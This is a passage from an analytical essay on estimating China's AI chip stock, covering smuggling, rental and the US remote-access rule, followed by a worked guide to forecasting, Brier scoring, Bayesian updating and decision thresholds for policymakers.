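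A reader of the article pointed to another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops, it equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals half as many.

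### How to estimate smuggling

Feith cited an estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025. It comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers made the estimate in two ways, from the chips that left legal supply chains and from the chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed alleged cases from indictments and news reports, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. In the other, about 50,000 chips appear to be missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI discounted the total because some allegations may be false, then divided it by the share of smuggling that it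 thinks becomes public. It put that share at 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. For the same cases, the estimate is eight times as high at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both draw on some of the same cases.

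Epoch AI's combined figure is 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, although its count of smuggled chips is only 23 per cent higher. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes fewer. A single new indictment can also change these estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

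Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on catching smugglers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Taiwanese and Chinese customs records. Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, while China records imports by where they were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China.

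That mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The price is better evidence. Servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips, not far from Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 for 2025. But some of the servers may have held chips with export licences.

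The same analysts estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that means 750,000 to 1 million chips. This total is well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000, but it includes most of 2026 and relies partly on private data that outsiders can't check.

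### Why the totals differ

Analysts often get different totals because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, make up a third of China's compute, but they would be only about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million. Epoch AI's comparison leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Rental also affects comparisons with the United States. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the American share at about 75 per cent. On those figures, the United States has five times as much compute as China if rented chips count as Chinese, and eight times if they do not. Published ratios cover a similar range. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one,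 and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

Estimates of Chinese production also differ in what they count. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. That implies about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year. ChinaTalk credits Huawei alone with 700,000 over roughly two years, or 350,000 a year. Part of the difference probably comes from Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts, because ChinaTalk counts every chip Huawei sold, while IFP counts what Chinese factories can make.

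Huawei's 700,000 H100-equivalents are only 3.5 per cent of the world total. Nvidia still led China's AI chip market in 2025, with a 55 per cent share, according to an analyst at Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

### How large the refusal was

The reported stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would equal about a fifth of ChinaTalk's total, or from an eighth to a third depending on where in the interval the total falls. This counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's figures support, since they count an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 and give it about 15 per cent of an H200's arithmetic power.

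The stock would have been a third of all the compute inside China, though the true share in November was probably a little lower because China had added other chips since the spring. It would also have been more than China had bought legally from foreign chipmakers since 2020. At IFP's rate, Chinese factories would need more than two years to make as much.

H100-equivalents leave out memory, so they understate how much capacity for running models China lost through the refusal. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that work, China's H20s would be worth almost 1.3 million more H100-equivalents than in the table. An analyst should therefore use one measure for training and another for running models.

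### The November 2026 rule as a test

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule intended to stop companies from avoiding export controls by using chips in third countries (BIS 2026). The rule restricts rental, one of the two sources of foreign compute in the substitution explanation.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on more than two and a half times as many chips of similar speed. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need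 licences, with exceptions for some American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule reduced China's future supply of rented chips without changing the quality of Huawei's. Each explanation implies a different reaction.

| Explanation | Expected reaction to losing rented chips |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Companies move the work to Chinese chips with little delay |
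| Substitution | Companies suffer, and Beijing becomes readier to admit H200s |
| Protection | Companies suffer, but Beijing keeps Nvidia out and promotes Chinese chips |
| Bargaining | Beijing offers concessions in return for easing the rule |
| Security | Beijing treats the rule as proof that American supply is unreliable |
| Low-priority | Beijing does little to replace the lost compute |
| Bluff | Beijing claims not to need the chips but quietly admits more |

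Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", and a day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Wu's statement is stronger evidence than Lau's, because a cloud company has little to gain from telling investors that it may grow more slowly. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Alibaba was still working out how the rule would affect it.

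Lenders and suppliers acted on the same expectation. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance. At least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries in South-east Asia. Chinese factories could not quickly make up the shortfall, because the chipmaker SMIC was already running at 98 per cent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

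This is further evidence against the sufficiency explanation, and it supports the main premise of the substitution explanation, that rental mattered. Hutong Research estimates that rental provides roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the rule, IFP had projected that rental would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, when it could make up about a third of China's compute. That growth would have been three times the stock in Hong Kong, so Beijing could have refused that stock and still expected its companies to gain a great deal of foreign compute.

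But these reactions do not show that Beijing refused the H200s *because* its companies could rent. A government protecting Huawei would also have refused them, and its companies would now be complaining just as loudly. Whether Beijing lets in more H200s after the rule would help distinguish the two explanations, but this is hard to observe while Nvidia's halt to shipments lasts. The halt also makes the price of H200 servers an unreliable measure of the rule's effect. The price had already tripled before the rule, and the halt could have caused any later rise.

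Beijing's public response doesn't help much either. The commerce ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule, but it would probably have objected under any of the explanations. The test will become more informative after February, when data centres without licences face further restrictions. Even then, Chinese companies may move some work to the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

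The rule's long-term effect depends on enforcement and on Chinese chip production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict controls on rental and smuggling, along with ending H200 licences, would widen the American lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly.

### What a chip count leaves out

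A chip count includes broken and idle chips. ChinaTalk did not subtract burned-out chips from its count, and Nvidia will not service smuggled ones. Even working chips rarely reach their peak speed. DeepSeek's published figures imply that its chips ran at about 35 per cent of their rated speed when it trained V3. A developer that reached 50 per cent could do the same work in the same time with 30 per cent fewer chips.

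Chinese companies can probably use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk also doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and distant data centres. The chips that train a model together have to exchange data quickly with each other, but not with engineers in China. Lau's warning that the rule would delay Tencent's training also suggests that rented chips are useful for training.

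A chip count does not measure gains from better algorithms, which let a developer build an equally good model with less compute, or gains from copying another company's model. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) describes distillation from American models as a new challenge for chip restrictions. A Chinese company that trains its model on an American model's answers needs fewer chips of its own, because the American company has already paid for the compute that trained the original.

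A rough calculation suggests how much these factors matter together. According to IFP, the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a country with one-seventh as much compute would be about 14 months behind:

log(7) / log(5) = 1.2 years

A ratio of nine would imply that Chinese models are 16 months behind, but the gap is smaller than that. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026, which agrees with Epoch AI's seven-month average and CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Better algorithms and distillation may explain why the gap is smaller, but so may how each country uses its chips. American companies run models for more customers, and the chips they use for this are not available for training.

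The lead may grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months as Chinese developers contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. It also quotes a Chinese industry analyst who expects the gap to "persist for quite some time". The models released so far can't show what the November rule has done, because their developers trained them before it took effect.

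### Finding a hidden project

A national total is almost useless for detecting a secret project. A project with 100,000 H100s would have about fifty times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, but it would make up less than 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, which is smaller than the margin of error.

China could also create a powerful project without adding chips. Parrack considers whether China could pool its compute while the United States could not. In early 2026, IFP equated two million H200s with the compute of one laboratory the size of OpenAI. By pooling everything, Beijing could therefore have given one project somewhat more compute than a leading American company had. That would have left China's other AI companies with no compute, so partial pooling is more plausible, but the national total would be the same either way.

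To find such a project, analysts would have to look at individual sites. Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 100,000 H200s would need about 150 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is hard to hide in one place. But a photograph of the roof does not show whether the chips inside come from Nvidia or Huawei, or whether the building holds ordinary servers. Electricity records can also mislead, because inefficient chips use more power than efficient ones to provide the same computing power. An analyst who did not know which chips were inside could badly overestimate the site's capability.

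Neither method shows what the chips are doing. An engineer or procurement official could tell an intelligence agency whether a site was training a secret model or answering customers' questions, as Oleg Penkovsky told the CIA how few missiles the Soviet Union had. A single source may be wrong or lying, so such a report is most useful for directing satellites and other sources to the right place.

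Inspection can establish how many chips are at a known site. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Beijing would have to agree to similar checks in China, and inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites, because a government with a secret project would not declare it.

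Washington could measure how much computing power Chinese firms rent, and it would not need Beijing's consent. ChinaTalk recommends making cloud companies identify their customers and report how much compute Chinese firms use. These reports would replace much of the guesswork about rented compute, the largest item in ChinaTalk's count, although Chinese firms could still hide behind foreign subsidiaries or intermediaries.

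## How forecasters can use such evidence

"Is China ahead in AI?" is a poor question for a forecaster, because two people who agree on every fact could still answer it differently if one is thinking of chips and the other of models. A forecast needs a question with a date, a number and a source for resolving it, and the question should cover only one kind of capability or one decision.

### Questions that will have answers

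| Question | What it measures | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Will the best Chinese model trail the best American one by more than seven months on Epoch AI's index on 30 June 2027? | Quality of released models | An average lag of seven months, with gaps from 4 to 14 |
| Will Huawei be selling the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by 30 June 2027? | Ability to make chips | The Ascend 950PR arrived roughly on time |
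| Will Nvidia report H200 sales to China for the quarter ending in April 2027? | Choices by Beijing, Washington and Nvidia | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, then a halt |

The forecaster starts from measurements or past events and only then adjusts for bans and slogans. The second question also needs to be paired with one about quantity. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, but given its shortage, Huawei could meet that date and still deliver very few.

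The forecaster then lists the possible explanations of the rival's behaviour and what each one predicts. Suppose the question is whether at least 500,000 of the 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered will reach the mainland by 30 June 2027. The question is void if Washington or Nvidia stops the sales first, so that it tests only Beijing's choice. The probabilities in the second column come from the earlier worked example with three explanations, and those in the third are again illustrative.

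| Explanation | Probability now | Probability that the cards arrive | If they arrive | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 6% | 0.1 | 2% | 8% |
| Protection | 62% | 0.3 | 53% | 67% |
| Bargaining | 32% | 0.5 | 45% | 25% |

Multiplying the second column by the third and adding the products gives a forecast of 35 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the last two columns, which the forecaster can fill in before knowing the answer. They show that the answer would help distinguish protection from bargaining but would hardly change the probability of sufficiency. A better question for learning about the quality of Chinese chips would be whether a leading Chinese laboratory will train its next flagship model entirely on them.

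Once the date has passed, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The 35 per cent forecast would score 0.12 if the cards do not arrive and 0.42 if they do. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

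Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes that an event has a 30 per cent chance can expect 0.21 by reporting 30 per cent, but 0.25 by reporting either 10 or 50 per cent. Skill has to be judged by the average score over many questions, because an event given a sensible 35 per cent forecast will still happen about a third of the time, and the forecast will then score badly.

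### Ten reports of one ban

A forecaster who updates on every news story can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance that Chinese chips are adequate, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a ban on Nvidia's chips is twice as probable if they are. Learning of the ban raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent. If the forecaster treats three reports of the ban as independent, the odds double three times:

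1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or 67 per cent

Newspapers will repeat the news of a ban whether Chinese chips are good or bad, so further reports can make a reader more certain only that the ban exists. Someone who is already certain of that should keep the estimate at 33 per cent. Counting ten reports as separate evidence would wrongly raise it to 99.6 per cent.

As with a ban and its exemptions, the forecaster has to judge each new item given the items already counted. For example, a government that has just banned foreign chips will probably praise domestic ones whether or not they are adequate, so a slogan about self-reliance adds little to the evidence from the ban. If the probability of the slogan after a ban is 0.95 when the chips are adequate and 0.9 when they are not, the slogan raises the estimated probability that they are adequate only from 33 to 35 per cent.

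This kind of dependence is often hard to see in news stories. In August 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* and Tom's Hardware both reported the first sizeable H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware relied on the Financial Times, and Deccan Chronicle credited an earlier report in its headline. Nvidia's quarterly sales figure was much better confirmation that chips were moving, because it came from the company's accounts.

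Careful research can have the same problem. ChinaTalk's two estimates of China's compute both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and their authors compared results only after finishing. The demand-based estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that China uses 20 per cent of its capacity. ChinaTalk based that percentage on conversations and on the range other people commonly propose. At 15 per cent the estimate would be 3.7 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million. If the people who proposed the range already had a total in mind, some of the agreement between the two estimates came from the choice of percentage.

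### Scoring a forecast of China's compute

In the first half of 2026 the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast how much compute China would acquire that year. He expected the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with a 90 per cent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 per cent of this compute to come from legally imported H200s, 25 per cent from Chinese-made Huawei chips, and the rest from smuggled chips or Huawei chips illegally made abroad.

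The next table compares his forecast with a rough count of what China has acquired so far. In the table, a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s and an H200 as one, so he was expecting about 480,000 H200s.

| Source of compute | Forecast for 2026 (B300-equivalents) | Rough count by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 192,000 | 36,000–49,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 80,000 | 100,000–140,000 |
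| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 48,000 | 88,000–154,000 |
| Total | 320,000 | 224,000–343,000 |

The H200 count comes from Nvidia's sales in the two quarters to October, at $27,000 a chip. The Huawei figures use the annual rates implied by IFP and ChinaTalk, although IFP's covers all Chinese chipmakers and ChinaTalk's includes chips with foreign parts. For smuggling, the table uses the 220,000 chips that the suspicious customs records suggest. The low figure assumes that none are Blackwells, and the high figure assumes that half are. The table leaves out Huawei chips made abroad.

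On this count, the total is well inside Grunewald's interval. He gave that interval a 90 per cent chance of containing the total, so his Brier score would be (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. But he expected four to five times as many H200s as China has bought, and his forecast of the total looks accurate mainly because the other sources supplied more chips than he expected. These errors may be connected, since companies that could not import H200s legally had more reason to buy smuggled chips.

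The H200 forecast was wrong about what Beijing would choose. Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of the chips, Nvidia had them ready and Chinese companies wanted them. For the forecast to be right, Beijing had to let most of them in, and it did not. The forecast of Huawei chip output, which measured China's own capability, was much closer, though probably 20 to 43 per cent too low.

Someone who sees only that H200 imports fell far short of the forecast might conclude that China needed the chips less than Grunewald thought. Forecasters could prevent this by separately estimating the probability that Beijing opens the market, the number of imports if it does, and the number if it doesn't. A single interval for imports also hides that the likely outcomes fall into two groups, with few in between.

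The result also depends on what "acquire" means. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies may each have American permission for up to 100,000 H200s but must keep most of them outside the mainland. Grunewald left out rented chips because the renter does not own them, which suggests that he would count a chip that ByteDance owned in Hong Kong but not the chips there that still belonged to Nvidia. If Chinese companies had owned all 600,000, his forecast of H200s would have been too low.

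Leaving out rented compute makes the forecast easier to score but less useful for judging what China can do. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute.

### Other forecasts about Chinese chips

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will not close its gap with Nvidia this decade, even if it keeps to its roadmap and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its older manufacturing process. The first Ascend chip built this way should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to combine stacking with a much more advanced process. Because the forecast is about capability, Beijing cannot easily make it come true through import policy. To score it, Epoch AI would have to state whether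 the gap is in the speed of one chip or in each company's total output.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's advanced factories could process 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It concluded that China was on track to make more than enough AI processors for a large domestic market. Huawei's later admission of a shortage does not refute the forecast, because SemiAnalysis was counting processors without their high-bandwidth memory. A forecast of finished chips would have been more useful for judging China's compute.

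Market share is a poor measure of capability. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an analyst forecast that would have seemed extreme two years ago. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But if the forecast comes true, it will mostly be evidence that Beijing kept Nvidia out.

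### What makes forecasts more accurate

Much of the best evidence on forecasting comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the most successful team, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 questions on world events, and the researchers calculated their Brier scores. The researchers assigned volunteers to different methods at random, so they could tell which methods helped.

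Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over the four years. It taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. Working in teams also helped. Each year the project put its best 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams, and as a group they stayed ahead the following year, so their success was not just luck. The volunteers soon learned whether they had been right. Analysts of hidden capability can get similar feedback only by asking smaller questions whose answers will become known.

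Agencies can also correct probabilities after analysts have given them. A forecaster is well calibrated if, say, 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen. The NATO officials in Friedman's study were poorly calibrated, as the statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 58 per cent of the time. Those statements have an average Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent. Replacing every 90 with 58 would improve the score to 0.24.

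The correction has to be based on the same group's record on similar questions. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that the analysts were underconfident. Lowering these analysts' probabilities, which would help the officials Friedman studied, would have made their forecasts less accurate.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami took the British analysts' probabilities about the four tribes, adjusted each person's to add up to 1, and then pooled them across people. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. ACH may make pooling less useful. In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, pooled judgements were more accurate before people used ACH than afterwards, and the difference grew with the number of people in the pool.

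Pooling forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. For example, the three American estimates of Soviet missile launchers from August 1960 averaged 133, but the real number was 4.

Forecasters should also be less confident in a pooled forecast when its contributors share information. Suppose two analysts both start at 50 per cent and move to 70. If they relied on independent evidence, the combined forecast is 84 per cent, but if they read the same report, it is still 70. The Good Judgment Project gained accuracy by pushing its pooled forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent, which makes sense when people know different things. Analysts of Chinese chips often read the same few anonymous stories, so adjusting their average this way would be much harder to justify.

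### From an estimate to a decision

A decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on probability. The next table gives invented losses for three responses an American official could choose to the possibility that China is ahead in AI.

| Response | Loss if China is not ahead | Loss if China is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 80 |
| Improve security and monitoring | 5 | 40 |
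| Race, with less safety testing | 60 | 30 |

A stronger response is worthwhile when the probability that China is ahead exceeds this threshold:

threshold = extra cost if unneeded / (extra cost if unneeded + saving if needed)

Compared with carrying on, better security increases the loss by 5 if China is not ahead and reduces it by 40 if it is, so it is worthwhile when the probability that China is ahead exceeds 5/45, or 11 per cent. Going further and racing increases the loss by another 55 if China is not ahead and reduces it by only another 10 if it is, so the threshold for racing is 55/65, or 85 per cent. An official who puts the probability at 30 per cent should therefore improve security but not race.

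Another official might accept the 30 per cent but think racing less dangerous, with losses of 35 and 10 instead of 60 and 30. The threshold for racing would then be 50 per cent. Disputes about whether China is ahead can be disagreements about these losses, which more intelligence about China's chips will not settle.

The fear of racing against an imagined lead is reasonable. The missile gap shows that a government can greatly overestimate a rival, and in AI the rival would probably respond to the race. Patell and Guest warn that other countries might attack to prevent a decisive American lead, even if no such lead is technically possible, or develop AI more recklessly to keep up. An American race against an imagined Chinese lead could provoke the same reactions, so the 60 should include the harm they would do.

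Being surprised by a real lead could be just as serious. Analysts can also underestimate a rival, as they did before the Soviet atomic test of 1949. A government that wrongly believes a rival in AI is years behind may leave its own systems poorly defended against the rival's best models, and may not have time to fix this once it discovers the mistake. The 80 in the table represents that danger.

Neither fear is a reason to change the estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that China is ahead, but an analyst reports 20 per cent to be safe. The official compares this with the 11 per cent threshold, which already allows for the harm a surprise would do. The analyst's caution counts that harm a second time, and the official pays for measures that are not worthwhile at 10 per cent.

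The exaggerated estimate could also mislead an official facing a different decision, such as whether to keep export controls, who might drop them too early after reading that Chinese chips are probably adequate. And if analysts adjust their probabilities to be safe, nobody can later tell from their Brier scores whether they misjudged China or were only being careful.

Forecasters can also use thresholds to judge whether more evidence would change a decision. If China were 1.4 times as likely to refuse foreign chips again when it is ahead as when it is not, another refusal would raise a 30 per cent estimate that China is ahead to 38 per cent. To justify racing under the first set of losses, the evidence would have to be about 13 times as likely if China is ahead as if it is not.
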